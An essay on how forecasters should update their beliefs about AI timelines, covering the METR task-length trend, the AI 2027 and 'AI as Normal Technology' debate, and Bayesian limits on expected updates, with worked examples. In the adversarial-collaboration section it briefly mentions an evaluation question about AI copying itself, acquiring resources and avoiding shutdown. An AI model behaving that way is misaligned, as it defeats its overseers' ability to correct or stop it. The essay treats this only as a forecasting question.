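*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 forum post, attacked people who used METR's trend to justify expecting AGI before 2030. On that trend, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks sometime between late 2028 and early 2031. The author thought that important new ideas take at least a month, and perhaps as long as a PhD, so the trend reasonably suggested human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040. An earlier date required AI to speed up AI research, an argument the author found circular because it would only persuade people who already believed that rapid trial and error with current methods leads to AGI.

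A commenter asked what the world would look like if AGI were coming before 2030. The author replied that in many respects it would look the way it already did. If so, most of what people could observe in 2025 was weak evidence either way. But the author also listed some differences, and said they would change their mind mainly if language models produced novel insights, but also if METR's results held up. Someone objected that the lack of such insights so far meant little, since very few humans ever have one and AI might only manage it when AGI was already close. That seems right, because insights were unlikely in 2025 under both views, so their absence was weak evidence, though their arrival would have been strong evidence.

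In 2026 the author added a note to the top of the post: "It looks like I was wrong!"

### What a side assumption costs

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, though they didn't present this as a firm forecast. The best models around that date had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours, which would put the curve's ceiling at 3 to 4 hours, or perhaps 6 after METR's change of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model above 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

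Their second model was harder to test because it stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened, so earlier results could do little to distinguish it from the exponential. It treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the basic language model and one from training it to reason step by step, and gives each its own S-curve. One curve is still rising when the other levels off, so the product can look exponential for years. In November, Newsroom America reported that METR's update found some abilities still improving exponentially.

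That counts against a plateau, but Ge and colleagues had said that growth could continue if there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they left it to others to judge how likely that was. A believer in the plateau can now say that such a breakthrough must have happened. Philosophers of science call this kind of added assumption an auxiliary hypothesis. How much it weakens the case for a plateau depends on how probable the believer thought a breakthrough was beforehand.

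Suppose the believer had given a new breakthrough a 20% chance. Continued growth was 90% likely with a breakthrough and 5% likely without one:

P(growth | plateau view) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

If continued growth had a 90% chance under the exponential view, it was about 4 times as likely as under the plateau view, and someone who started at even odds should now give the plateau view a 20% chance. If the plateau view is right, the chance that a breakthrough happened has risen from 20% to 82%. Combined with the assumption of a breakthrough, the plateau view now fits the result very well, so it's easy to forget that the result was about two bits of evidence against it.

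The believer could have given a breakthrough 90% from the start. Continued growth would then have had a probability of 0.815 under the plateau view, which would have lost only 0.14 bits. But if growth had stopped, the plateau view would have gained only 0.9 bits on the exponential view, instead of 3 bits with the 20% assumption. If a believer never gives the probability, nobody can work out how much the result counts for or against the view, though withholding it may seem to avoid both drawbacks.

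### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt a technology even after it works. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will automate AI research and then improve extremely quickly.

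That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They found none and went on to write a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best humans on all the benchmarks in the leading companies' recent technical reports. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team thought this only somewhat more likely than not, as Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

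Narayanan and Kapoor can accept record benchmark scores because they think benchmarks are poor measures of useful work. An AI that beats people at fixing the software bugs in a benchmark might still be unable to replace a software engineer. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe a "big gap between models and products". The *AI 2027* team agrees there is a gap but thinks it is smaller. Higher scores won't settle that disagreement. A better test is what happens after AI masters a benchmark, such as whether software companies soon hand whole jobs to it.

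Narayanan and Kapoor have also said that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the decade. They think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better AI systems. In July, Narayanan maintained in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity of this kind. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which takes the opposing view, expected a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, so it would count heavily against that view if none appears by the mid-2030s.

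Both sides could learn something in less than ten years if they attached probabilities to earlier dates. Suppose, for illustration, that Narayanan gave such a loop a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and Kokotajlo gave it 60%. Its arrival by then would favor Kokotajlo's view by 3.6 bits, and its absence would favor Narayanan's by 1.2 bits. Without a probability, a view qualified by "unless and until" can't lose support from the result that should count most against it.

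The joint statement also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, though whether that counts is debatable because humans had posed the problems. If it does count, both sides were wrong, but the result could still favour one of them, just as the Olympiad gold favoured Yudkowsky although both he and Christiano had thought it unlikely. The *AI 2027* team had more reason than Narayanan and Kapoor to expect early discoveries, because they already thought strong AGI in 2027 was plausible. A result that surprises both sides may therefore help researchers choose between their views more than another success they both predicted.

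### Patel, Erdil and the mathematical proofs

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) gives rapid progress in mathematics as an important reason. AI had produced hundreds of results that leading researchers had failed to obtain for decades, and had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

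Patel's argument depends on a similarity between mathematics and AI research. AI is very good at well-defined problems where it can check its answers, keep trying and combine ideas from distant fields. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this, but replies that AI companies mostly need training methods that work, and care much less about theory. He also cites figures from inside the companies, such as Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

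In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) keeps his earlier objection that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He changed his mind mostly about whether that weakness would hold back AI research.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, did not move nearly as far. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median for full automation as 2040. Erdil mainly doubts a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI so efficiently that a fixed stock of chips yields about ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil still expects rapid progress, including AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

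Erdil can accept all the proofs and still have this doubt. A mathematician can check a proof without running a large experiment, but an AI company may need thousands of chips to find out whether a new training method works. AI would have been about as likely to succeed in mathematics whether or not a shortage of chips holds back AI research, so the proofs are weak evidence on that question. They are stronger evidence that AI can do difficult research when it can check its answers, which is the part of the argument Patel had doubted. The milestones also differ, because AI could match the best experts in every field some years before it automates all work.

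It is less clear that a long-timeline view predicted the proofs. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the industrial revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. They expected "a lot of very smart" AI systems, but thought these would be only one part of the transition. That is compatible with great success in mathematics, but it isn't a forecast of such success and includes no date or probability for a major proof.

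Other people with longer timelines clearly expected less. The sceptic of METR's trend had said that novel insights would be most likely to change their mind, and Christiano had put the chance of even an Olympiad gold at only 8%. The proofs were probably less likely on long-timeline views as a whole than on short-timeline views, so someone who gives weight to several long-timeline views should move some credence to shorter timelines. Among the long-timeline views, they should favour those like Erdil's, on which very clever AI is not enough.

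### Finding a question that separates the views

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes its 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most.

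For each question, participants forecast the risk under each possible answer. The researchers then gave the question two scores. The first measured how much a participant should expect the answer to change their own forecast, and the second measured how much the answer should narrow the gap between the groups. The second score is more useful for settling a dispute. In an invented example about timelines, one forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and another gives it 10%.

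| Question and forecaster | Chance of yes | AGI by 2035 if yes | AGI by 2035 if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI master a certain benchmark? (short timeline) | 95% | 62% | 22% |
| Will AI master a certain benchmark? (long timeline) | 90% | 11% | 1% |
| Will AI run a research project alone? (short timeline) | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Will AI run a research project alone? (long timeline) | 10% | 46% | 6% |

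The gap starts at 50 percentage points. If AI masters the benchmark, as both expect, the gap widens to 51. If AI fails, which is unlikely, it narrows to 21. If we weight each outcome by the average of their two probabilities, the expected gap is about 49 points, so the benchmark result should narrow the gap by only about one point. The answer to the research question would narrow it by 16 points, to 34, whichever way it turns out.

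The real questions did much worse. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close about one point, or 5%, of the 20-point gap. Discussion did not help much either, as neither group moved substantially towards the other during the study.

Measuring in percentage points makes the questions look somewhat weaker than they were. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% and multiplies their odds by ten reaches only 1.2%. This closes the gap between the two sides by about one percentage point, even though the evidence was worth more than three bits. A question can therefore be a good test of a view even when it leaves the two sides far apart.

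The groups were closer on a broader and slower set of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about how soon serious harm might come, which is hard to test with questions that end in 2030.

For Patel and Erdil, a more promising test is whether AI progress at a company speeds up greatly while its chip supply stays the same. A software-only singularity requires that, and Erdil thinks it is unlikely in the next few years. But the leading companies keep buying more chips, so researchers would have to estimate how much of any speed-up came from the chips and how much from AI doing the research.

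## How far an expected result can move a belief

In the adversarial collaboration, participants said in advance what they would believe after each possible answer. Under probability theory, someone who strongly expects a result can't consistently plan to become much more confident in any view when it arrives. The maximum increase in their confidence depends only on how strongly they expected the result.

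### Today's credence is an average

A result E will either happen or not, so the probability that a view V is right has two parts:

P(V) = P(V and E) + P(V and not E)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both parts gives the law of total probability:

P(V) = P(V | E) × P(E) + P(V | not E) × P(not E)

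If you update by Bayes' rule, your credence in V will be P(V | E) if you see the result and P(V | not E) if you don't. Your credence today is therefore the average of these two, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007).

Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) give a coin-toss example in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*. An analyst starts with even odds that a coin is fair or has an unknown bias, with every bias equally plausible. After five heads in a row, the analyst's credence in an unknown bias is 84%. The next toss has an 80% chance of heads, which would raise the credence to 90%, and a 20% chance of tails, which would lower it to 60%. The average, 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60%, is the same 84%. The analyst will probably be more confident of a bias after the next toss, but the expected change is zero.

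Rearranging the law shows how the two possible changes must balance:

(gain if E happens) × P(E) = (loss if E fails) × P(not E)

If a result that a researcher expected with 80% probability raises their confidence in a view, the opposite result would have lowered it by four times as much. At 90%, the drop would have been nine times as large as the rise, and at 99%, ninety-nine times as large.

A person breaks the rule if every outcome would make them more confident of the same thing. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women and described the witch trials in 1631. The court took an accused woman's guilt as proven whether or not she was afraid in prison. A forecaster would make the same mistake by treating an impressive new model as a sign that AGI is near, and a disappointing one as a sign that the company is hiding something better.

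### The ceiling

In the law of total probability, the term for failure, P(V | not E) × P(not E), can't be negative. Dropping it gives

P(V) ≥ P(V | E) × P(E)

and so

P(V | E) ≤ P(V) / P(E)

If you gave a result probability p beforehand, observing it can multiply your credence in any view by at most 1/p. For a result you expected at 90%, that maximum is about 1.11, so a view you held at 30% can rise to at most 33.3%. It rises that far only if the view implied that the result was certain, in which case not getting the result would have refuted the view.

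The view's probability also has a floor, because the same ceiling applies to the belief that the view is wrong. That belief starts at 70% and can rise to at most 77.8%, so the view's probability can't fall below 22.2%. The table gives the range for other values of p.

| Probability of the result beforehand | Largest multiplier | Where a view held at 30% can end up if the result happens |
|---|---|---|
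| 50% | 2 | 0% to 60% |
| 75% | 1.33 | 6.7% to 40% |
| 90% | 1.11 | 22.2% to 33.3% |
| 99% | 1.01 | 29.3% to 30.3% |
| 100% | 1 | 30% |

Failure is another matter. Suppose the view held at 30% gave the result a probability of 99%, and the overall probability was 90%:

P(V | E) = 0.30 × 0.99 / 0.90 = 0.33

P(V | not E) = 0.30 × 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.03

Success raises confidence in the view by three percentage points, and failure would have lowered it by 27. Someone who sees the success may feel they learned nothing, because they are no longer thinking about the failure that would have taught them a lot.

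A result is guaranteed to leave a forecaster's beliefs unchanged only if the forecaster was certain of it. If they gave it a 90% chance, their credence in a particular view of AI timelines should stay the same only if the result was also 90% likely under that view. An expected result is therefore a reason to update a little, and a forecaster who dismisses every such result can miss a large cumulative change. Ten results in a row, each given a 90% chance in light of the earlier ones, had a joint probability of only 35%. Together they could multiply the credence in a view by up to 2.9, enough to raise it from 30% to 86%.

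You can also use the ceiling to check a claim that somebody expected a result. If the result raised their credence in a view from 30% to 50%, they can't consistently have given it more than a 60% chance beforehand, since 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If they did, they have overreacted, or their earlier credence was wrong.

### Limits on what you will believe later

In a 2023 essay on the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same limit to future beliefs. You should never think it more than 50% likely that your credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If your credence is 1% now and you see a 60% chance that it will be 2% next year, your expected credence next year is at least 1.2%, so your credence should already be above 1%.

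The limit also applies to the chance that you will ever reach 2%, even briefly. If you stopped updating when you first reached it, your average final belief across all possible outcomes would still have to be 1%.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that someone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of about 8% if the AI was built. When he imagined facing such systems, 8% seemed far too low, and soon after publishing the estimate he more than doubled it. In 2021 he should have given an increase that large less than a 50% chance of happening. He allows that new evidence may have justified the change, but thinks the original number may simply have been wrong.

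### Should beliefs follow a random walk?

This may seem to imply that a good forecaster's credences can't keep moving in one direction. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander raising this point about a wartime Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day. If a share price fell twenty days in a row, some investor would notice around the tenth day and bet on further falls, which would end the pattern. Alexander wondered why forecasters hadn't done the same.

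Yudkowsky took a stricter view in a public Facebook post. He wrote that a slightly better reasoner watches other people update slowly in directions that were obvious years earlier. That reasoner has already made the whole update, and afterwards their beliefs follow "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". In the simplest random walk, each step is equally likely to go up or down. Yudkowsky also wondered whether Metaculus would give saner forecasts if its users predicted what their own forecast would be in three years.

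His earlier *Update Yourself Incrementally* (2007) sets a weaker condition, requiring only that the weighted mean of your possible future credences equal your present one. This allows a likely small rise to be balanced by an unlikely large fall, as with the coin.

Sometimes you should update before the evidence arrives. In a debate about AI timelines, Yudkowsky argued that you can sometimes work out which way you would move "if you knew any specifics instead of none", a remark that *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* tries to explain. If every fact you might learn would move you the same way, the average of your future credences differs from your present one, and you should move now. But you have to be right about every fact, and you usually can't rule out news that would move you the other way.

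### Lewis's argument from skew

Greg Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, replied that Yudkowsky's standard would rule out good forecasts. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who agreed with that forecast should also have expected that the next piece of news would probably favour him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. The average stays at 60% if good news comes two thirds of the time.

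These moves imply that good news was 70% likely if Macron was going to win and about 62% likely if he was going to lose, so good news is only modest evidence that he will win. If three independent pieces of news have those same likelihoods, there is a 30% chance that all three are good, which would raise the forecast to 69%, and only a 4% chance that all three are bad. A forecaster who updates correctly is therefore about eight times as likely to make three rises in a row as three falls.

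The skew comes from the starting credence. A forecaster at 60% who will eventually learn the answer has a 60% chance of ending at 100% and a 40% chance of ending at 0%, so upward moves will tend to be more common along the way. The imbalance grows as the starting credence gets closer to certainty. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* compares this with the odds during a sports match in which one side has a large lead that it could still lose. Deadlines add further skew because time passes without the event happening.

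A belief can even drift predictably towards an outcome you think unlikely. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and believe there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%, though you will still expect to live. Because you gave seeing no sign an 80% chance, it can raise your estimate to at most 10%, which is 8% divided by 0.8. You would need another reason to raise it to 50%.

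Lewis also warned against admiring people because the crowd keeps moving towards them. For example, a crowd might correctly say 90% on each of ten questions while one forecaster says 99% on all of them. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd moves up towards the forecaster. After the first three or four, the forecaster would probably look ahead of everyone else. The tenth event doesn't happen, and the forecaster finishes with a worse average Brier score than the crowd, 0.196 against 0.180. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to "yes" and "no", so lower is better.

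I don't see that problem with using a random walk as a rough picture of how often to update, as long as nobody treats it as a requirement.

 

Kwa calculates in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that a belief starting at 50% and moving one percentage point at a time takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, that would be four or five steps a week. A commenter named Lawrence replied with the example of someone who assigns a 50% chance to an event, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning. Their credence falls by about a tenth of a point each week unless the event happens. Both patterns obey conservation of expected evidence. Kwa and Lawrence agreed that well-informed people rarely face the second situation, because some evidence nearly always arrives early, and that superforecasters make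 many small updates in practice.

### When steady drift is a fault

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* applies the argument from skew to beliefs about AI. Suppose you think AI will cause an apocalypse unless someone first works out, at some unpredictable time, how to make it safe. Each month without a solution makes you slightly more pessimistic, and a convincing solution would make you much more optimistic. Going straight to 100% confidence in an apocalypse, as someone who saw only your rising pessimism might advise, would ignore the chance of a solution.

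A commenter on that post pointed out that even when drift is a mistake, jumping ahead may make it worse. For example, people you respect might announce, one after another, that they have come to believe something. They may all have read the same technical argument, which you can't assess yourself. Each announcement is some evidence, but if you treat them as independent, you will count the argument many times and become too confident. The correction is then to move part of the way back toward your earlier belief.

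So the forecaster's expectations before each move matter. Someone who rises from 60% to 63% on good news should be able to describe the bad news that would have taken them to 54%, and should have given it about a one in three chance. If they can't think of any, or would have explained it away, their 60% was too low. Drift is also a fault when an expected result moves a credence past its ceiling. Outsiders can seldom check for either fault, because people rarely publish their reasoning in enough detail. Statistical tests can help when a forecaster has answered many questions.

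Without such details, drift is still weak evidence of slow updating. One commenter on Lewis's argument guessed that the pattern on Metaculus was about twice as likely if its users were updating too slowly as if they were updating correctly, but admitted making up the figure. At that ratio, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the users were updating too slowly would raise it to 67%.

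Repeated misses in one direction also need careful interpretation. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 already allowed for some acceleration and still looked too low by March, and Cotra concedes with the word "again" in the post's title that it wasn't the first time. But even a perfect forecaster's medians are too low half the time, so two independent forecasts have a 25% chance of both being too low. If the same acceleration caused both misses, they are closer to one mistake than to two independent ones.

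### Believing an argument without feeling it

In his essay, Carlsmith describes a drift that comes from the forecaster's own psychology. He had expected language models to improve quickly and had no particular reason to think they would stop, yet part of him was surprised when he tried the new models of early 2023. He reacted similarly to a paper about an experiment in which 25 AI characters in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party. A friend had told him months earlier that AI agents would soon be living in simulations, and he had not doubted it, but the paper still made him feel that he might be living in a simulation himself.

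He explains this by distinguishing what people accept intellectually from what they feel in their gut. A person can agree that powerful AI is coming while it still feels abstract, much as a young man can agree that war is horrible before he has seen a trench. The person's early estimate leaves out the reaction they will have later.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem using GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. Someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Before its release, they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. When GPT-6 turns out to be as smart as they expected, their estimate jumps to 50%. But a result they thought 80% likely should have raised it to at most 0.18 / 0.80, or 22.5%. If 50% is the right estimate now, their earlier overall estimate should have been 42%.

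This inconsistency could cost them money. Before the release, they think a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe would be worth $20 if GPT-6 turned out scary smart, so they would agree to sell one for $30 on that condition. If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, they will value the ticket at $50 but still have to sell it for $30.

A forecaster can use the ceiling to see that the two estimates conflict, but not to tell which is wrong. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who has seen more, but he makes an exception for known biases. For example, someone who knows they will panic on a plane should not raise their estimate of a crash today for that reason. He also warns against keeping a bad estimate just to look consistent. If the old estimate was careless, the forecaster should admit it and update as far as the evidence warrants.

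A programmer may predict that AI will soon handle long coding tasks, and then move their expected date for AGI years earlier after watching it do so for an afternoon. Before changing the date, they should ask whether the AI did anything they hadn't predicted. If it didn't, either they didn't fully account for the prediction when they set the old date, or they are giving the demonstration too much weight.

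### Forecasts that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows how real timelines drift. It lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave AGI, defined as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a 50% chance of arriving, in forecasts going back to 2018. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026.

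| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
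| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Some of the early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is a guess based on his 2018 estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, counting a revision to 2035 in mid-2024. If he had followed advice to update all the way, he would have chosen a date before 2031. His next two revisions moved the median later, to 2033 and then 2035.

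The run of earlier dates may still have included mistakes. In 2021 Lifland's views roughly matched a forecast that gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036. By January 2026 he gave AGI a 50% chance by the start of 2035. If we ignore the difference between the milestones, his credence had risen up to fivefold, and in 2021 he should have given such a rise no more than about a 20% chance. Events with a 20% chance are common enough that this doesn't prove the 2021 forecast was unreasonable, but Lifland said in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

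Lifland's reason for moving from 2038 to 2035 is more doubtful. He has partly forgotten it, but thinks he moved at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. He was right to move if they had arguments he hadn't heard, but if they were mostly reacting to the same models and benchmarks as he was, he may have counted that evidence twice.

The shifts to later dates in 2025 had more specific causes. Lifland cited corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo moved his date to the end of 2029 after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, whose analysis he broadly agreed with. Greenblatt had found that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Even so, a forecaster who had taken the arguments for an eight-hour horizon seriously had to lengthen their timeline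 when AI didn't reach it.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their forecasts under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They wrote that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for the Automated Coder because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If he had fully expected a model that good, seeing it would have justified little change, but the group says the progress surprised them.

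The August update made the dates only slightly earlier, but the group became somewhat more confident in them. The group's three methods had given similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised Lifland and colleagues. Such agreement can justify a narrower distribution without moving its median. It would be stronger evidence if different people had set up each method, but the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three. They mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

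A single reversal like this can be rational, but a forecaster should not expect to keep swinging back and forth. If you are at 20%, the chance that you will later reach 30% is at most two thirds. From 30%, the chance that you will fall back to 20% is at most seven eighths, because your credence that the claim is false would have to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore less than 0.5%.

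In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, and they now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Good evidence can move a forecast away from what later turns out to be true, so this revision doesn't show that Kokotajlo should have kept his old AGI median of 2027 throughout. In 2025 he had seen slower progress than his scenario described, and nobody could yet see the results of 2026.

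## What an on-trend result does to a forecast of dates

Forecasters usually report their revisions as a new median, but a forecast can change a lot while its median stays the same. This can happen when AI progresses for a year at about the pace the forecaster thought most likely, because such a year is evidence against both the earliest dates and the latest ones.

### A year on trend

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.2 that AI progress is about to speed up (the fast view), 0.6 that it will continue at its recent pace (the middle view), and 0.2 that it is about to flatten out (the slow view). Progress then stays on its recent trend for a year. Under the middle view, the probability of such a year was 0.6, since even steady progress has good and bad years. Under each of the other two views, it was 0.1.

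| | Fast | Middle | Slow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before the year | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Probability of an on-trend year | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Credence after the year | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | |
| Milestone arrives by an early date | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 35%, then 31% |
| Milestone arrives by a middle date | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50%, then 50% |
| Milestone arrives by a later date | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 76%, then 83% |

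After a Bayesian update on the year's result, the median stays at the middle date, but an early arrival and a very late one are both less likely. The chance that the milestone falls between the early and the later date rises from 41% to almost 52%.

The pace did not change as the fast and slow views had each predicted, so the forecaster now has less confidence in both. The probability that the milestone arrives by the early date depends heavily on the fast view and hardly at all on the slow one, so it falls. For the later date, the fast and middle views both give arrival a similarly high probability. Most of the doubt comes from the slow view, which the forecaster now believes much less, so the probability of arrival by then rises.

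An on-trend year can be the most likely outcome and still be far from certain. Suppose a faster year had an 85% chance under the fast view and a slower year had a 5% chance, with those figures reversed under the slow view and both at 20% under the middle view. Overall, a faster year and a slower year then each had a 30% chance. A faster year would have raised the probability of the early date from 35% to about 58%, and a slower year would have cut it to about 18%. The on-trend year changed it by only four points, but it also ruled out both larger changes.

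The same on-trend year can move two forecasters in opposite directions. One who leans towards fast progress, with credences of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, lowers their probability for the early date from 59% to 40%. One who leans towards slow progress, with credences of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6, raises theirs from about 18% to 25%. Both updates are correct, and they shrink the gap between the two forecasters from 41 points to 15. An on-trend year does little to separate two views that both predicted it, but it can bring together people who expected the trend to break in opposite directions.

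### When a forecast gets wider

A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should reduce the group's uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive. The group replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily increase. They would probably become slightly more confident if that year's progress pointed to the same dates or earlier ones, but might become less confident if it pointed to later dates. They would have to spread their forecast over more years, and computing power and the number of researchers would be growing more slowly in those later years.

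The mathematics supports this if you measure uncertainty by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(date) = average of Var(date | result) + Var(mean date | result)

The last term can't be negative, so the average variance after a result is never larger than the variance before it. A single result can still increase the variance. Someone might have a 90% credence that a milestone will come in 2029 and a 10% credence that it will come in 2050, which gives a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 6.3 years. A result that is nine times as likely if the date is 2050 as if it is 2029 would leave them at even odds and raise the standard deviation to 10.5 years, so they would be less sure of the date despite having learned something important.

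A forecaster can also narrow a forecast too much. The three-view example assumes that the list of views is complete, but an on-trend year doesn't rule out a slow view that nobody has thought of and that would have predicted the same year. Halstead allowed for this in August 2026. The group's forecasting model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. According to Lifland and colleagues, Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors the model leaves out.

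### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published a revised forecast with much the same structure. His milestone was the full automation of AI research and development, which he later described as the point where firing all the human staff would slow the work by only about 5%. At the start of 2025, he gave it a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and about 50% by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

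Growth that year was not slow by historical standards, but Greenblatt had thought much faster growth quite plausible. AI companies had greatly increased training by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks, without a very large jump in ability. He also thought the data fitted a single jump with o3, an OpenAI model released that April, followed by growth closer to the old rate.

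Greenblatt explained the lower figure for 2029 by listing the steps that would have to come first. AI would probably need an 80% time horizon of about a month by the start of 2028. He gave this about a 25% chance, since the horizon would have to double every 96 days on average and he expected it to double about every 170. Automating research engineering would then probably take well over a year, with a median of perhaps two years. Fully automating the research would take roughly another 3 to 18 months. He thought some of these steps would go faster if the first came early, but that an arrival before 2028 would now probably require a large breakthrough.

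It was harder to judge how the same data should change the probability for 2033. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for raising it. Progress on or above the trend was evidence against the view that AI progress would level off soon after GPT-4, and it gave people more reason to extend METR's trend with a fairly fast doubling time. But he decided that this didn't outweigh the absence of the very fast progress he had thought plausible.

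In the three-view example, the probability for the later date went up. Greenblatt's went down, probably because he had given more weight to very fast progress than to an early plateau. If you change the credences in the example to 0.3 for fast, 0.7 for middle and 0 for slow, there is no slow view to discredit, and an on-trend year also lowers the probability for the later date, from 88% to 86%.

His numbers also suggest that he did count the evidence against a plateau. He lowered his probability of arrival before 2029 by ten points. If he had spread those points across all later dates in proportion to what he already gave them, his figure for 2033 would have fallen to 43%, but he put it at 45%. These are round numbers, so the two-point difference is only a hint, but it is in the direction his argument implies.

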